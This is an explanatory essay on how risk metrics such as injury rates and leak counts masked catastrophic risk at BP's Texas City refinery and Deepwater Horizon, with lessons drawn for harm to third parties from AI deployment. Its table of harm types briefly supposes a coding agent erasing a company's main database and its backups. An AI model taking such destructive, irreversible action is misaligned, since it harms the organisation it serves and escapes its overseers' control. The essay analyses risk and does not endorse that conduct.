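# How Organisational Risk Metrics Can Hide Catastrophic Harm to Third Parties from AI Deployment

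## What do risk metrics count, and whose harm?

A risk metric is a number that an organisation uses to judge how much harm its work does or might do. Refineries calculate staff injury rates, banks add up fraud losses, and AI companies estimate how often a chatbot responds badly to someone in distress. Managers track these numbers and use them to compare sites and sometimes to set bonuses. This works well as long as the numbers cover the worst of the harm, but sometimes they don't. Before the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, worker-injury figures looked good while the risk of a major accident grew. Organisations that build or use AI could make a similar mistake.

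### The choices behind a metric

The designer of a risk metric has to choose which event to count, whose harm makes it count, what total to divide by, and over what period. The metric's subject of harm is the person or body whose harm counts. The recordable injury rate, a standard safety figure in American industry, counts injuries that need more than first aid, and its subject of harm is the worker. The rate is expressed per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A plant with six such injuries in 1.5 million hours has a rate of 6 × 200,000 / 1,500,000, or 0.8.

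The detailed definitions in a risk metric can determine whose harm it counts. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, has a top class for the most serious chemical accidents. An injury to an employee puts an accident in that class if it keeps the employee off work for a day. An injury to a third party, meaning someone who neither works for the organisation nor buys or uses its product, does so only if it leads to hospital admission or death, so an injury to a neighbour whom a doctor treats and sends home is not enough.

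A risk can look small as a percentage but large as a number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT, in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* gives the equivalent number as about 1.2 million people a week, out of 800 million users.

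The figure drops to 0.05% when it is measured as a share of messages instead of users, even though OpenAI counted implicit as well as explicit signs in that version. This is presumably because people in crisis also send plenty of messages about other things. Over a year instead of a week, the share of users could be almost anywhere between 0.15% and 7.8%, assuming a steady user base. It would be near the bottom of that range if the same people were in crisis every week, and at the top if each week brought entirely different people.

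A metric that counts a different event measures something else. OpenAI also estimated that it had made ChatGPT's responses in this area 65% less likely to fall short of the company's own standards. That figure measures the model's behaviour, while the 0.15% measures the state of the users and might not change however much the model improved. Neither is a count of people who went on to hurt themselves, and OpenAI gave no such count.

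OpenAI's estimates covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, which are all dangers to the user. Alongside the 0.15%, OpenAI gave no rate for users planning to attack someone else. It handles that danger separately. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's later work on recognising risks that only become clear over time covers harm to others as well as self-harm.

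All of these numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 messages in a million show suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If the false alarm rate rises to 0.2%, the total number of flags increases by more than two-thirds, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

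### Everyday injuries and major accidents

Industrial safety has two branches. Occupational safety, also called personal safety, aims to prevent everyday injuries to workers, such as falls, crushed fingers and vehicle accidents. Process safety aims to prevent fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material from industrial plant. Both kinds of accident can happen in the same place. CCPS gives the example of an employee who falls off a ladder at a chemical unit. If the employee simply slipped, the fall is an ordinary workplace injury, even though it happened at a chemical unit. If a chemical release caused the fall, it is a process safety event.

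The two branches also differ in who gets hurt. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), set up by BP after the Texas City explosion and chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, observed that personal hazards mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process accidents can injure or kill many people at once, including members of the public living near the refinery. Specialists call a source of such accidents a major hazard, meaning something that rarely goes wrong but can kill many people or cause very large damage when it does.

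Most injuries and deaths at work come from everyday hazards. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that injury statistics therefore mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards, and a company that also faces a major hazard can't rely on them to show how well it manages that one. He notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely an airline flies by its lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep staff off work.

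An airline's staff injury rate would be a misleading measure of flight safety for two reasons. The causes of a baggage handler's strained back have very little to do with the causes of a plane crash. The rate also covers only employees, while most of the people on board are passengers.

In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) drew a related distinction between individual and organisational accidents. In an individual accident, the person who makes the mistake is often the one who gets hurt, and the damage doesn't spread far. Organisational accidents have many causes at different levels of a company, are extremely rare in any one field, and can devastate what Reason calls "uninvolved populations". In hazardous technologies, then, rare accidents also tend to harm outsiders, which makes it easy to treat rarity and harm to outsiders as a single problem.

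### Barriers, precursors and indicators

Barriers are the equipment, procedures and human actions that people rely on to prevent or limit a major accident, such as a relief valve or an operator who shuts the plant down in time. Reason pictured them as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move about. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up for a moment, so such accidents are rare. A plant can therefore run for years with serious holes in several barriers and no accident to reveal them. Reason described this with a phrase from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called safety "a dynamic non-event". Staff see no accidents and assume that none will happen.

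A precursor is an event on the path to a major accident that went no further, such as a gas leak that never ignited. Precursors are more frequent than major accidents, and a company that investigates them can find out which barriers are weak. Britain's Health and Safety Executive notes in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for the chemical industry, that often only chance decides whether a failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome.

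Safety specialists divide their measures into lagging indicators, which count failures or harms that have already happened, and leading indicators, which measure whether safeguards are in place and working before harm occurs. The distinction is not always clear. At a plant, the share of safety alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule is clearly a leading indicator, and the number of alarms that fail in a real emergency is a lagging one, but the share of alarms that fail during testing could be classed as either. Most of the examples in HSE's guide treat such test results as leading, though Hopkins found one that treats them as lagging.

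Hopkins doesn't think it matters much whether an indicator is called leading or lagging. In his view, it should bear on the controls against a major accident and count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Leading indicators aren't automatically better. For example, a company could audit its precautions against trips and falls on schedule for years without learning anything about its explosion risk.

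This vocabulary applies to AI fairly easily. OpenAI's review team is a barrier against violence by users. A planned attack that the team spots and the police then prevent is a precursor. If the company tested reviewers by adding invented threats to their queue, the share they caught would be a leading indicator. The number of attacks by users whom the team had missed, or had reviewed and let go, would be a lagging indicator.

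### Developers, deployers and everyone else

An AI developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product, service or decision. OpenAI is both the developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model is only a deployer.

Users are the easiest victims to notice because they have accounts, leave logs and send complaints, while third parties may do none of these things. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". The same appendix uses "third-party" in a different sense, common in business, to mean outside suppliers of technology.

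Suppose a fraudster uses a voice app to imitate a young man and calls his grandmother to ask for money. One company trained the voice model, another sells the app, and the fraudster is the app's paying customer. The grandmother has no account with either company. If she reports the fraud, she will go to her bank or the police, so her loss may never appear in either AI company's records.

In a far graver case, the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented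 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The legal action over the shooting against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

These are allegations, but whatever the courts decide, the people who were shot are third parties with respect to this harm. Some of them may well have used ChatGPT, but the harm came from someone else's use of it, so a metric of harm to users would not count it.

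### Frequent or rare, and to whom

Harms fall into six combinations of how often they happen and whom they hurt. A harm is "frequent" here if a single organisation experiences it often enough to work out a yearly rate. An organisation can go years without a case of a rare harm.

| | The organisation and its workers | Users | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Staff pay a fraudster who sent an AI-forged invoice | A chatbot gives a user wrong advice | A stranger makes a deepfake of someone who never used the tool |
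| **Rare** | A coding agent erases a company's main database and the backups | A user dies by suicide after a chatbot responded badly | An attacker makes a biological weapon with a model's help |

These placements are approximate. Suicidal crises appear in a small share of messages but affect many people, and the number of deaths that might follow is a separate count. OpenAI has reported that a California court has brought a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding because there are already so many.

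The same technology can also be counted under different risks, depending on who is assessing it. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review backed by more than 30 countries. The law firm Hogan Lovells drew practical lessons for companies from the same review, and many of them are about preventing fraud, such as having two people approve a payment or calling back on a known number. This advice is sensible, but it mainly addresses harm to the company.

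An organisation can make two errors, separately or together. It can count the wrong kind of event, by using the top row of the table as a guide to the bottom row, or the wrong victims, by using its own losses and its users' troubles as a guide to what happens to third parties. A bank might model its own rare and ruinous losses with great care but ignore harm to anyone else. An image-generation service might log every complaint from a stranger about a deepfake, and so track harm to third parties, without learning anything about catastrophes.

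There is stronger evidence that risk metrics count the wrong kind of event than that they count the wrong victims. The people who died at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon were at work, so those disasters bear directly on the first error and much less directly on the second.

Do organisations that build and use AI judge their safety by frequent, smaller harms while the risk of a rare disaster grows? Do they count harm to themselves, their workers and their users but miss harm to people who have no dealings with them?

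## How did the Texas City refinery look safe before it exploded?

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. A shelter-in-place order kept 43,000 people indoors. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. The CSB blamed failing equipment, tired operators, poor training and years of budget cuts. It also found that BP had been judging the refinery's safety by its injury rate, which was very low.

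### The accident

Operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet, and it was faulty. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off.

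The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure forced open three relief valves far below. The valves released the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum's 1950s design had no flare to burn off whatever escaped. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors who weren't needed for the start-up. They were working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

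### A very low injury rate

Before the explosion, the refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that they had achieved their "best ever" rate. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

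Much of this success was probably real. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker Panel, agreed that BP had greatly improved personal safety at its American refineries. The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", so some injuries may have gone unreported. But even if BP had reported every injury, the injury rate would have been a very poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

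The rate was also a poor guide to deaths. The standard American version leaves them out, while BP included them but counted each death the same as an injury. At a site where people work 4 million hours a year, three deaths would raise BP's rate by 0.15 (3 × 200,000 / 4,000,000), the same as three cuts that needed stitches.

The argument over injury rates continued after the explosion. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Charles Drevna, president of a refiners' trade association, said that refineries protect workers better than almost any other manufacturing industry. Bill Hoyle, a retired manager of investigations at the CSB, objected that Texas City had also had a very low injury rate while its process safety was "in shambles". Drevna may well be right about everyday injuries, but a low injury rate doesn't show that a refinery's process safety is sound.

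### What was happening at the plant

BP had other figures that were much less reassuring, and the table gives three of them for Texas City. A loss of containment is an escape of material from the equipment that should hold it. An action item is a fix called for in an audit, hazard review or investigation. The Baker Panel published the counts of losses of containment and overdue inspections, and the CSB published the closure rates for action items.

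| Measure | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process safety action items closed (target: 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Reported losses of containment rose by 52% in two years. Better reporting might explain some of the increase, though staff who feared the consequences of reporting had a reason to underreport. Overdue inspections had fallen steeply from 8,050 in 2000, which might have encouraged a manager who looked only at the trend. But the number was still very high, and the Baker Panel questioned how well BP measured it, partly because BP's refineries counted pipe inspections in different ways.

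Some of the clearest warnings were never counted. In the years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. In one, in February 1994, another tower in the unit overfilled and a cloud of vapour escaped from the stack. The refinery then belonged to Amoco, which merged with BP in 1999. Three of the eight releases were in no BP database, and the other five were recorded only as environmental releases. The company investigated two of the eight as safety incidents according to the CSB's detailed account, but none according to the CSB's summary.

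The tower had also repeatedly gone outside its operating limits during start-ups. The control system kept records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the day of the accident. In over three-quarters of them, liquid rose above the range of the level gauge, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. The level and pressure both stayed within their proper limits in only one of the 19. Operators didn't report these deviations, and managers didn't go through the computer records to find them. BP had a programme for detecting when equipment went outside its safe limits, but it wasn't fully working and didn't pick up high levels in the tower.

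These precursors were frequent enough to study, and they involved the same equipment that failed in March 2005. The liquid or vapour had not caused a disaster before, so the start-ups came to seem normal.

A simple count of deaths also showed that the refinery was dangerous. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 workers had died there. That is less than one a year on average, so the refinery could easily go a year, or even several, without a death and still be dangerous. Three of the deaths came in 2004. A contractor died in a fall inside a tower in May, and in September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of whom died. A corroded pipe had also burst that March, causing a $30 million fire that killed nobody.

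### What the staff knew and what executives heard

Many people at Texas City knew the refinery was dangerous. In November 2004 its managers showed supervisors photographs of 23 people who had died there and a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The site's manager then commissioned the Telos Group to study the refinery's safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

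Much of this did not reach BP's senior management. The refining and marketing business sent BP's chief executive a report that described "real advancements" in safety and related areas during 2004 but left out the three major accidents and the three deaths at Texas City. Bowman (2007), who had served on the Baker Panel, told a congressional committee in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* that BP combined its refineries' figures as they moved up the company, so formal reports to senior levels did not give separate results for each refinery.

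BP nearly gave its directors better information. In 2003 its central safety staff told a board committee that they would monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment. The Baker Panel found that the staff's next annual report to the committee included neither measure.

Some senior executives knew about the deaths, so poor reporting can't be the whole explanation. In October 2004 the refinery's manager showed pictures of the people who had died to the head of refining and marketing and other executives. The presentation blamed the accidents mainly on workers who broke rules and tolerated risk, even though two of the three accidents were failures of process safety. The managers proposed stricter discipline but offered no plan for the plant's failing process safety systems.

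The injury rate also appears to have affected at least one decision directly. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. This is one executive's account, but it is strong evidence that the injury rate helped persuade executives not to intervene further.

### The missed lesson of Grangemouth

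BP should have known not to rely on injury rates. In 2000 it had three serious incidents within weeks of each other at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, including a large fire. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and criticised BP for judging the risk of major accidents by how often injuries kept staff off work. BP accepted the point and told the regulator that such indicators could "provide a false sense of security" if the overall trend was improving.

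In 2004, three of BP's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. They recommended separate indicators for major hazards and warned that days away from work were not a good guide to process safety.

In 2001, BP issued a company-wide standard on process safety, partly in response to Grangemouth. The Texas City refinery compared its existing programme with the standard and decided it didn't need to change anything. The CSB later found that several BP managers, including senior leaders, knew and understood little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

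The company's own engineers, including one who worked at the refinery that exploded, had therefore given it the right diagnosis in writing, but its managers had no reason to act on it.

### How pay followed the wrong number

BP's bonus scheme at Texas City gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in the scheme. Senior managers also had individual performance contracts, which usually gave health, safety and the environment a combined weight of less than 20%. The safety measures in those contracts were deaths, injuries that kept staff off work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents.

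The refinery's process safety group tracked its own indicators, such as the closure of action items, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves. By 2004 none of them affected anyone's pay. The closure of action items had been part of the bonus formula until BP removed it in 2003, and the process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since then. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bonus had helped keep the rate up. The refinery was also under heavy pressure to save money, and had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

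The Telos consultants explained why managers had an incentive to focus on everyday injuries. An injury counted against the manager in charge at the time. If that manager put off replacing a pipe, the savings came at once, but the pipe might burst later, on "someone else's watch". An annual bonus based on the injury rate makes this problem worse because it pays managers before anyone can tell whether the maintenance they postponed will cause a disaster.

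BP raised the site's bonuses after the three deaths in 2004. In his message of 17 March 2005, the refinery's manager thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to increase their bonus scores "and improve all of our payouts!"

BP might have neglected the refinery even with better indicators. Executives had already learned from a 2002 study that the equipment was in poor condition, and a follow-up linked this to a decade of maintenance cuts. In late 2004, BP's refining leaders still asked for a 25% cut in the next year's budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut reversed. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety, but the Baker Panel said it didn't have enough information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

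Good indicators alone would not have repaired the plant. But executives who wanted to save money could point to an excellent safety figure, and nobody's bonus depended on the figures that were getting worse.

### The regulator used the same measure

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, made a similar mistake by prioritising workplaces with high injury rates for its general inspections. This is a sensible way to find warehouses where people are often hurt, but it would put a refinery with a third of the average injury rate near the bottom of the list.

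OSHA had known about this problem for 15 years. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that the petrochemical industry had a lower accident frequency than the rest of manufacturing, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities. It later created a special process safety inspection that could take weeks or months.

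Federal OSHA rarely carried out process safety inspections unless something had already gone wrong. Between 1995 and March 2005, it made nine planned inspections in the industries it had targeted, none at an oil refinery. Texas City had one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local programme. OSHA planned no inspections there in 2004, the year of the three deaths.

OSHA's shortage of staff was also to blame. An OSHA official told the CSB that the agency had only one fully trained and experienced process safety team in the country, with three or four inspectors. OSHA could not have inspected most sites, however well it chose them. In the 20 years before the explosion, it collected $77,860 in penalties from Texas City. Afterwards, it found 301 wilful violations there and fined BP $21 million.

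### Whose harm did BP count?

Texas City shows that an organisation can count the wrong kind of event, but it only partly illustrates how one can measure harm to the wrong people. BP was measuring harm to workers, and everyone killed and all 180 people injured were working at its site.

Most of the victims, including all of the dead and 131 of the injured, worked for contractors rather than BP. They were exposed to a dangerous start-up that other people were running, and nobody had time to sound the alarm before the explosion. But they were doing maintenance for BP inside its refinery, so they were not third parties in the same sense as a family living nearby.

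BP did pay some attention to outsiders. Its refineries had to file environmental reports on oil spills and chemical releases, and five of the eight releases from the stack appeared in a database only because of this requirement. BP's report on its refining and marketing business for 2005, prepared after the explosion, listed third-party deaths separately from workforce deaths. But a count of deaths can reveal a danger to neighbours only after one of them has been killed.

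BP's own financial losses were a better warning than its injury rate. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City had lost $136 million to process safety incidents so far that year, over 90% of the total for BP's refining business. That figure covered only harm to the company, but it was still useful because it reflected fires and equipment failures instead of falls and cut fingers.

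BP's rules for its chief executive are better evidence that the company counted harm to the wrong victims. Its management framework required him to consider how the health, safety and environmental consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value. It also barred employees from substituting their own attitude to risk for the shareholders'. Under these rules, an injury to a neighbour matters because of what it costs the owners, for example in compensation, fines or lost production.

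Even a chief executive who thought only of shareholders had a strong reason to prevent the explosion, which caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses. BP's stated aim of "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment" also covered everyone. The CSB did not list the clause among the causes of the accident. The clause shows how a company can fail to count harm to outsiders when it doesn't expect to pay for it, but there is no evidence that this happened at Texas City.

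The neighbours faced a much larger risk than broken windows. Three weeks before the explosion, BP gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an updated account of the refinery's worst possible accident, a release of toxic hydrogen fluoride that could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away. About 550,000 people lived within that distance. A single cloud wouldn't reach all of them, and the estimate didn't include how likely a release was. The EPA was responsible for protecting the public from such accidents but had never carried out a planned audit of the refinery's risk plan. The injury rate that helped to set bonuses at the refinery did not reflect the danger at all.

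At a refinery, workers and neighbours depend on many of the same barriers. A working relief valve protects contractors in trailers on the site as well as families outside the fence. If BP had paid its managers to reduce leaks and repair faulty alarms, it would have made both groups safer, even if it had never tracked the neighbours' safety separately.

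## Why did the figures mislead again before Deepwater Horizon?

After the Texas City explosion, BP followed the Baker Panel's advice and began to track fires and leaks across the company as well as injuries. In April 2010, a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing one of the worst environmental disasters in American history. BP had process safety figures this time, but they gave almost no warning because its main measure came from refineries, and drilling goes wrong in a different way.

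### The accident

Oil and gas deep underground are under great pressure. A drilling crew holds them back by keeping the well full of a heavy fluid called drilling mud. If the mud and the other barriers fail, oil or gas flows into the well, which drillers call a kick. The crew can usually stop a kick by closing the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the sea floor. If the crew doesn't stop it in time, the kick can become a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas.

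BP designed the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and a contractor, Transocean, owned and ran the rig. According to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the crew was plugging the well on 20 April 2010 so that BP could come back for the oil later. The cement at the bottom had failed to seal the well. BP and Transocean staff ran a pressure test that should have alerted them to this, but they misread the result. The crew then began removing the mud that was holding back the oil and gas. The only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, which was open.

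The crew didn't notice the flow until 9:42 p.m., when mud was already shooting onto the rig, according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling. They closed the blowout preventer, but gas had already risen past it, and the gas exploded within minutes. Eleven people died and 17 suffered serious injuries. The rig sank two days later. Oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days. The CSB puts the total at about 4 million barrels, while BOEMRE had earlier put it at almost 5 million.

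Everyone who died was working on the rig, but the spill also harmed people who had no connection to the rig. The CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports that the accident affected tens of thousands of people, including those who depended on the Gulf for their livelihoods.

A team of visiting executives was touring the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate.

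### BP's scorecard for the Gulf

BP's managers in the Gulf of Mexico regularly received a set of figures called the Maroon Book. The CSB published the figures for 2009, the last full year before the accident, some of which are in the table.

| Measure | BP | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of injuries causing days away from work | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recordable injury rate | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Losses of containment | 26 | 2 |
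| Flammable gas releases | 11 | 0 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 1 |
| Overdue inspections and tests | no number | no number |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | no number | no number |
| Actions from those assessments completed | no number | no number |

BP also recorded no deaths and no major incidents. It had 11 "high-potential" incidents, meaning ones that could have been much worse, but only one concerned process safety. A manager reading these figures would have had little reason to worry about an explosion.

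The scorecard was still an improvement on the bonus formula at Texas City, which had measured safety by injuries alone. But nearly all its numbers described things that had already gone wrong. BP listed four leading indicators but gave a number for only one, a count of reports on lessons from past incidents. The other three would have shown whether BP was inspecting its equipment and dealing with its worst hazards.

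The scorecard also had no count of kicks, although several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced them.

The contractors' figures suggest that the scorecard covered drilling poorly. In early 2010 BP owned only one of the drilling rigs it used in the Gulf, and Transocean operated the rest. Yet contractors accounted for just two of the 28 losses of containment and none of the gas releases. BP's figures presumably include its production platforms, so the comparison is rough, but most of the leaks seem to have come from producing oil and very few from drilling.

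BP used many of the same measures in the Orange Book, a quarterly report for its senior executives and board on exploration and production worldwide. The report included no targets, so a director could not tell from it whether 28 leaks was better or worse than BP had planned.

The performance contracts of BP staff connected with the well used still narrower measures. They included injury rates but left out several of the measures in the Maroon and Orange Books. BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf told the CSB that his contract had several goals for containing costs. It had no comparable goals for process safety. Cost targets helped cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10%. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP's management processes did not ensure that measures to save time and money would not increase overall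 risk.

Even after the blowout, in July 2010, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that the company's safety record had been improving, with recordable injuries, days away from work and deaths all falling. He called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend", but none of those three measures had tracked the risk of a blowout.

### Why leaks were the wrong thing to count

A refinery should keep its flammable material inside pipes and tanks, so a leak is a step towards a fire, and a large refinery can have enough leaks in a year to show a trend. But Hopkins argues in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB's inquiry, that a count of leaks is a poor measure of how well a company is managing the risk of a blowout.

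Some wells routinely give off gas as the drill cuts through rock, and crews normally vent it into the air. Gas alerts on the Deepwater Horizon were so frequent that one witness "didn't even hear them anymore". The crew did not report these releases as losses of containment. Hopkins argues that even if they had, reducing the number of releases would not necessarily have made a blowout less likely, because this gas does not come from a kick. He thinks companies should measure it separately because it can be dangerous in its own right.

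A kick happens inside the well. If the crew controls it, little or nothing may escape, so a count of leaks could miss it. Otherwise, the first recorded leak may be the blowout.

Oil spill figures were no better as a warning. BP told the National Academy of Engineering that its spill figures measured process safety, but Hopkins found that spills on drilling rigs tended to come from burst hydraulic hoses. Crews called a release a leak if it stayed on deck and a spill if it reached the sea. That distinction is useful for controlling pollution, but it doesn't help anyone judge the state of the well.

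The spill count did cover a kind of harm that can reach people outside the company. Every spill BP recorded in 2009 was smaller than 100 barrels, and the Macondo blowout released about 40,000 times that amount. A company can therefore count events that harm outsiders and still miss the danger of a disaster.

Counting blowouts wouldn't have worked either. The Gulf of Mexico had 39 between 1992 and 2006, or 2.6 a year across the whole industry. One company would have had far too few to tell whether its own risk was rising.

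Kicks are the obvious alternative because they come immediately before a blowout and are much more common than blowouts. Hopkins also considers them fairly hard to hide. A kick is a more clear-cut event than a gas leak. The weight of a leak is estimated from pressure, time and the size of the hole, so a company that wants a better figure has plenty of room to adjust it.

One objection is that difficult wells kick more often, so a company that drills them would look worse than one that doesn't. Hopkins accepts that this may be true, but suggests adjusting for it with an existing index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity. A single well may also have too few kicks for a meaningful rate, so he would count them across a company or region.

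Regulators in Norway and Australia already required companies to report kicks. The American regulator required reports of blowouts, fires and serious injuries, but not of kicks.

Transocean did count kicks, and its review of 2009 recorded 71 on its rigs around the world. The company's "biggest concern" was fluid coming up the riser, the long pipe between the sea floor and the rig, and bursting out on board, which had happened six times in one year. It advised crews to treat every sign of a kick as real and to close the well quickly. The CSB thinks BP and Transocean could have used this analysis to improve their planning and training if they had studied the risk together. The right figure was missing from BP's scorecard, but part of the problem was that nobody was using the figure Transocean already had.

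### How long it took to notice a kick

The number of kicks depends largely on the rock and the well's design. The time the crew takes to notice a kick is a better measure of the barrier that failed on 20 April, because the blowout preventer could work only if someone closed it in time.

On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the rig had a kick at the same well that went unnoticed for 33 minutes, according to Hopkins. He estimates that the crew took about 40 minutes to recognise the kick on the night of the accident. The CSB says that oil and gas flowed for almost an hour before anyone detected them.

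BP could see from the March kick alone that half an hour was too long a delay. According to BOEMRE, Transocean staff admitted to BP that the people involved had "screwed up by not catching" the kick, yet BP did not investigate the delay. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the difference between 33 and 40 minutes means very little.

BP's own rules required events like the March kick to be reported in its electronic incident system, but no report on that kick appeared there. One of BP's leaders for the well later said that reporting kicks was not normal practice in the deepwater Gulf, and that he hadn't known about the requirement. The system BP used to learn from incidents therefore had no record of a precursor at the same well that involved the same failure.

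The two companies already timed the crew's response to simulated kicks in unannounced drills, held perhaps once a week. Hopkins points out that these times could have served as an indicator for a single rig, where real kicks are too rare to provide one. The drills might have made the crew look better than it was, since people can get used to a weekly test. Still, comparing the drill times with the 33 minutes in March would have been easy and informative.

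Each week, Transocean and BP tested the parts of the blowout preventer needed for everyday drilling, but these tests couldn't reveal faults in the emergency system that was supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well automatically. The CSB found that both of that system's control units had wiring faults. One unit didn't work because its battery had run down. In the other, two coils that should have worked together opposed each other, and the unit probably worked only because a drained battery had disabled one coil. The blades meant to cut the pipe then failed to close fully because the pipe had buckled.

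At the time, neither American regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test this emergency system. A company could have passed every weekly test on schedule and scored perfectly on a leading indicator while the system it would need in a disaster was faulty.

### What Transocean measured and paid for

Transocean's leading indicators had a similar weakness. One was the number of safety observation cards submitted. Everyone on the rig had to submit a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. The cards were a reasonable way to notice someone without safety glasses, but a worker on deck couldn't see a wiring fault on the sea floor.

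The cards were also an unreliable record of everyday safety. Some workers were reluctant to report colleagues, and one told the CSB he had seen people fired because of a card. Others wrote unnecessary observations to meet the daily requirement. Crew members said safety meetings focused on how many cards they had submitted rather than what was on them.

In September 2009, seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that he wasn't convinced the company had the right leading indicators. The ones it used were really counts of incidents, he said, and had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". He suggested asking each rig manager how many tasks had gone ahead without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero, and then he wanted to ask how they knew. He admitted that this wasn't a scientific measure, but thought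 it would get managers out on deck to find out.

The company's injury figures weren't all reassuring either. By October 2009 it had recorded four deaths against a target of zero, and it was missing its targets for recordable injuries, serious injuries, potential severity and dropped objects. The Deepwater Horizon's injury rate was excellent by comparison.

Its 2009 bonus plan for top executives gave safety a weight of 20% and financial results 70%. The safety part used the recordable injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt workers, and a count of dropped objects that could have caused death or serious injury. The last measure was sensible because dropped objects are a major cause of death on rigs, but nothing in the formula dealt specifically with blowouts.

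In 2010, the year of the disaster, Transocean's injury rate was 0.74 and its potential severity score was 35.4. Its formula gave a safety payout of 115% for these results, and the company described 2010 as its "best year in safety". A board committee then set the injury-rate part of the payout to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the total to 67.4%.

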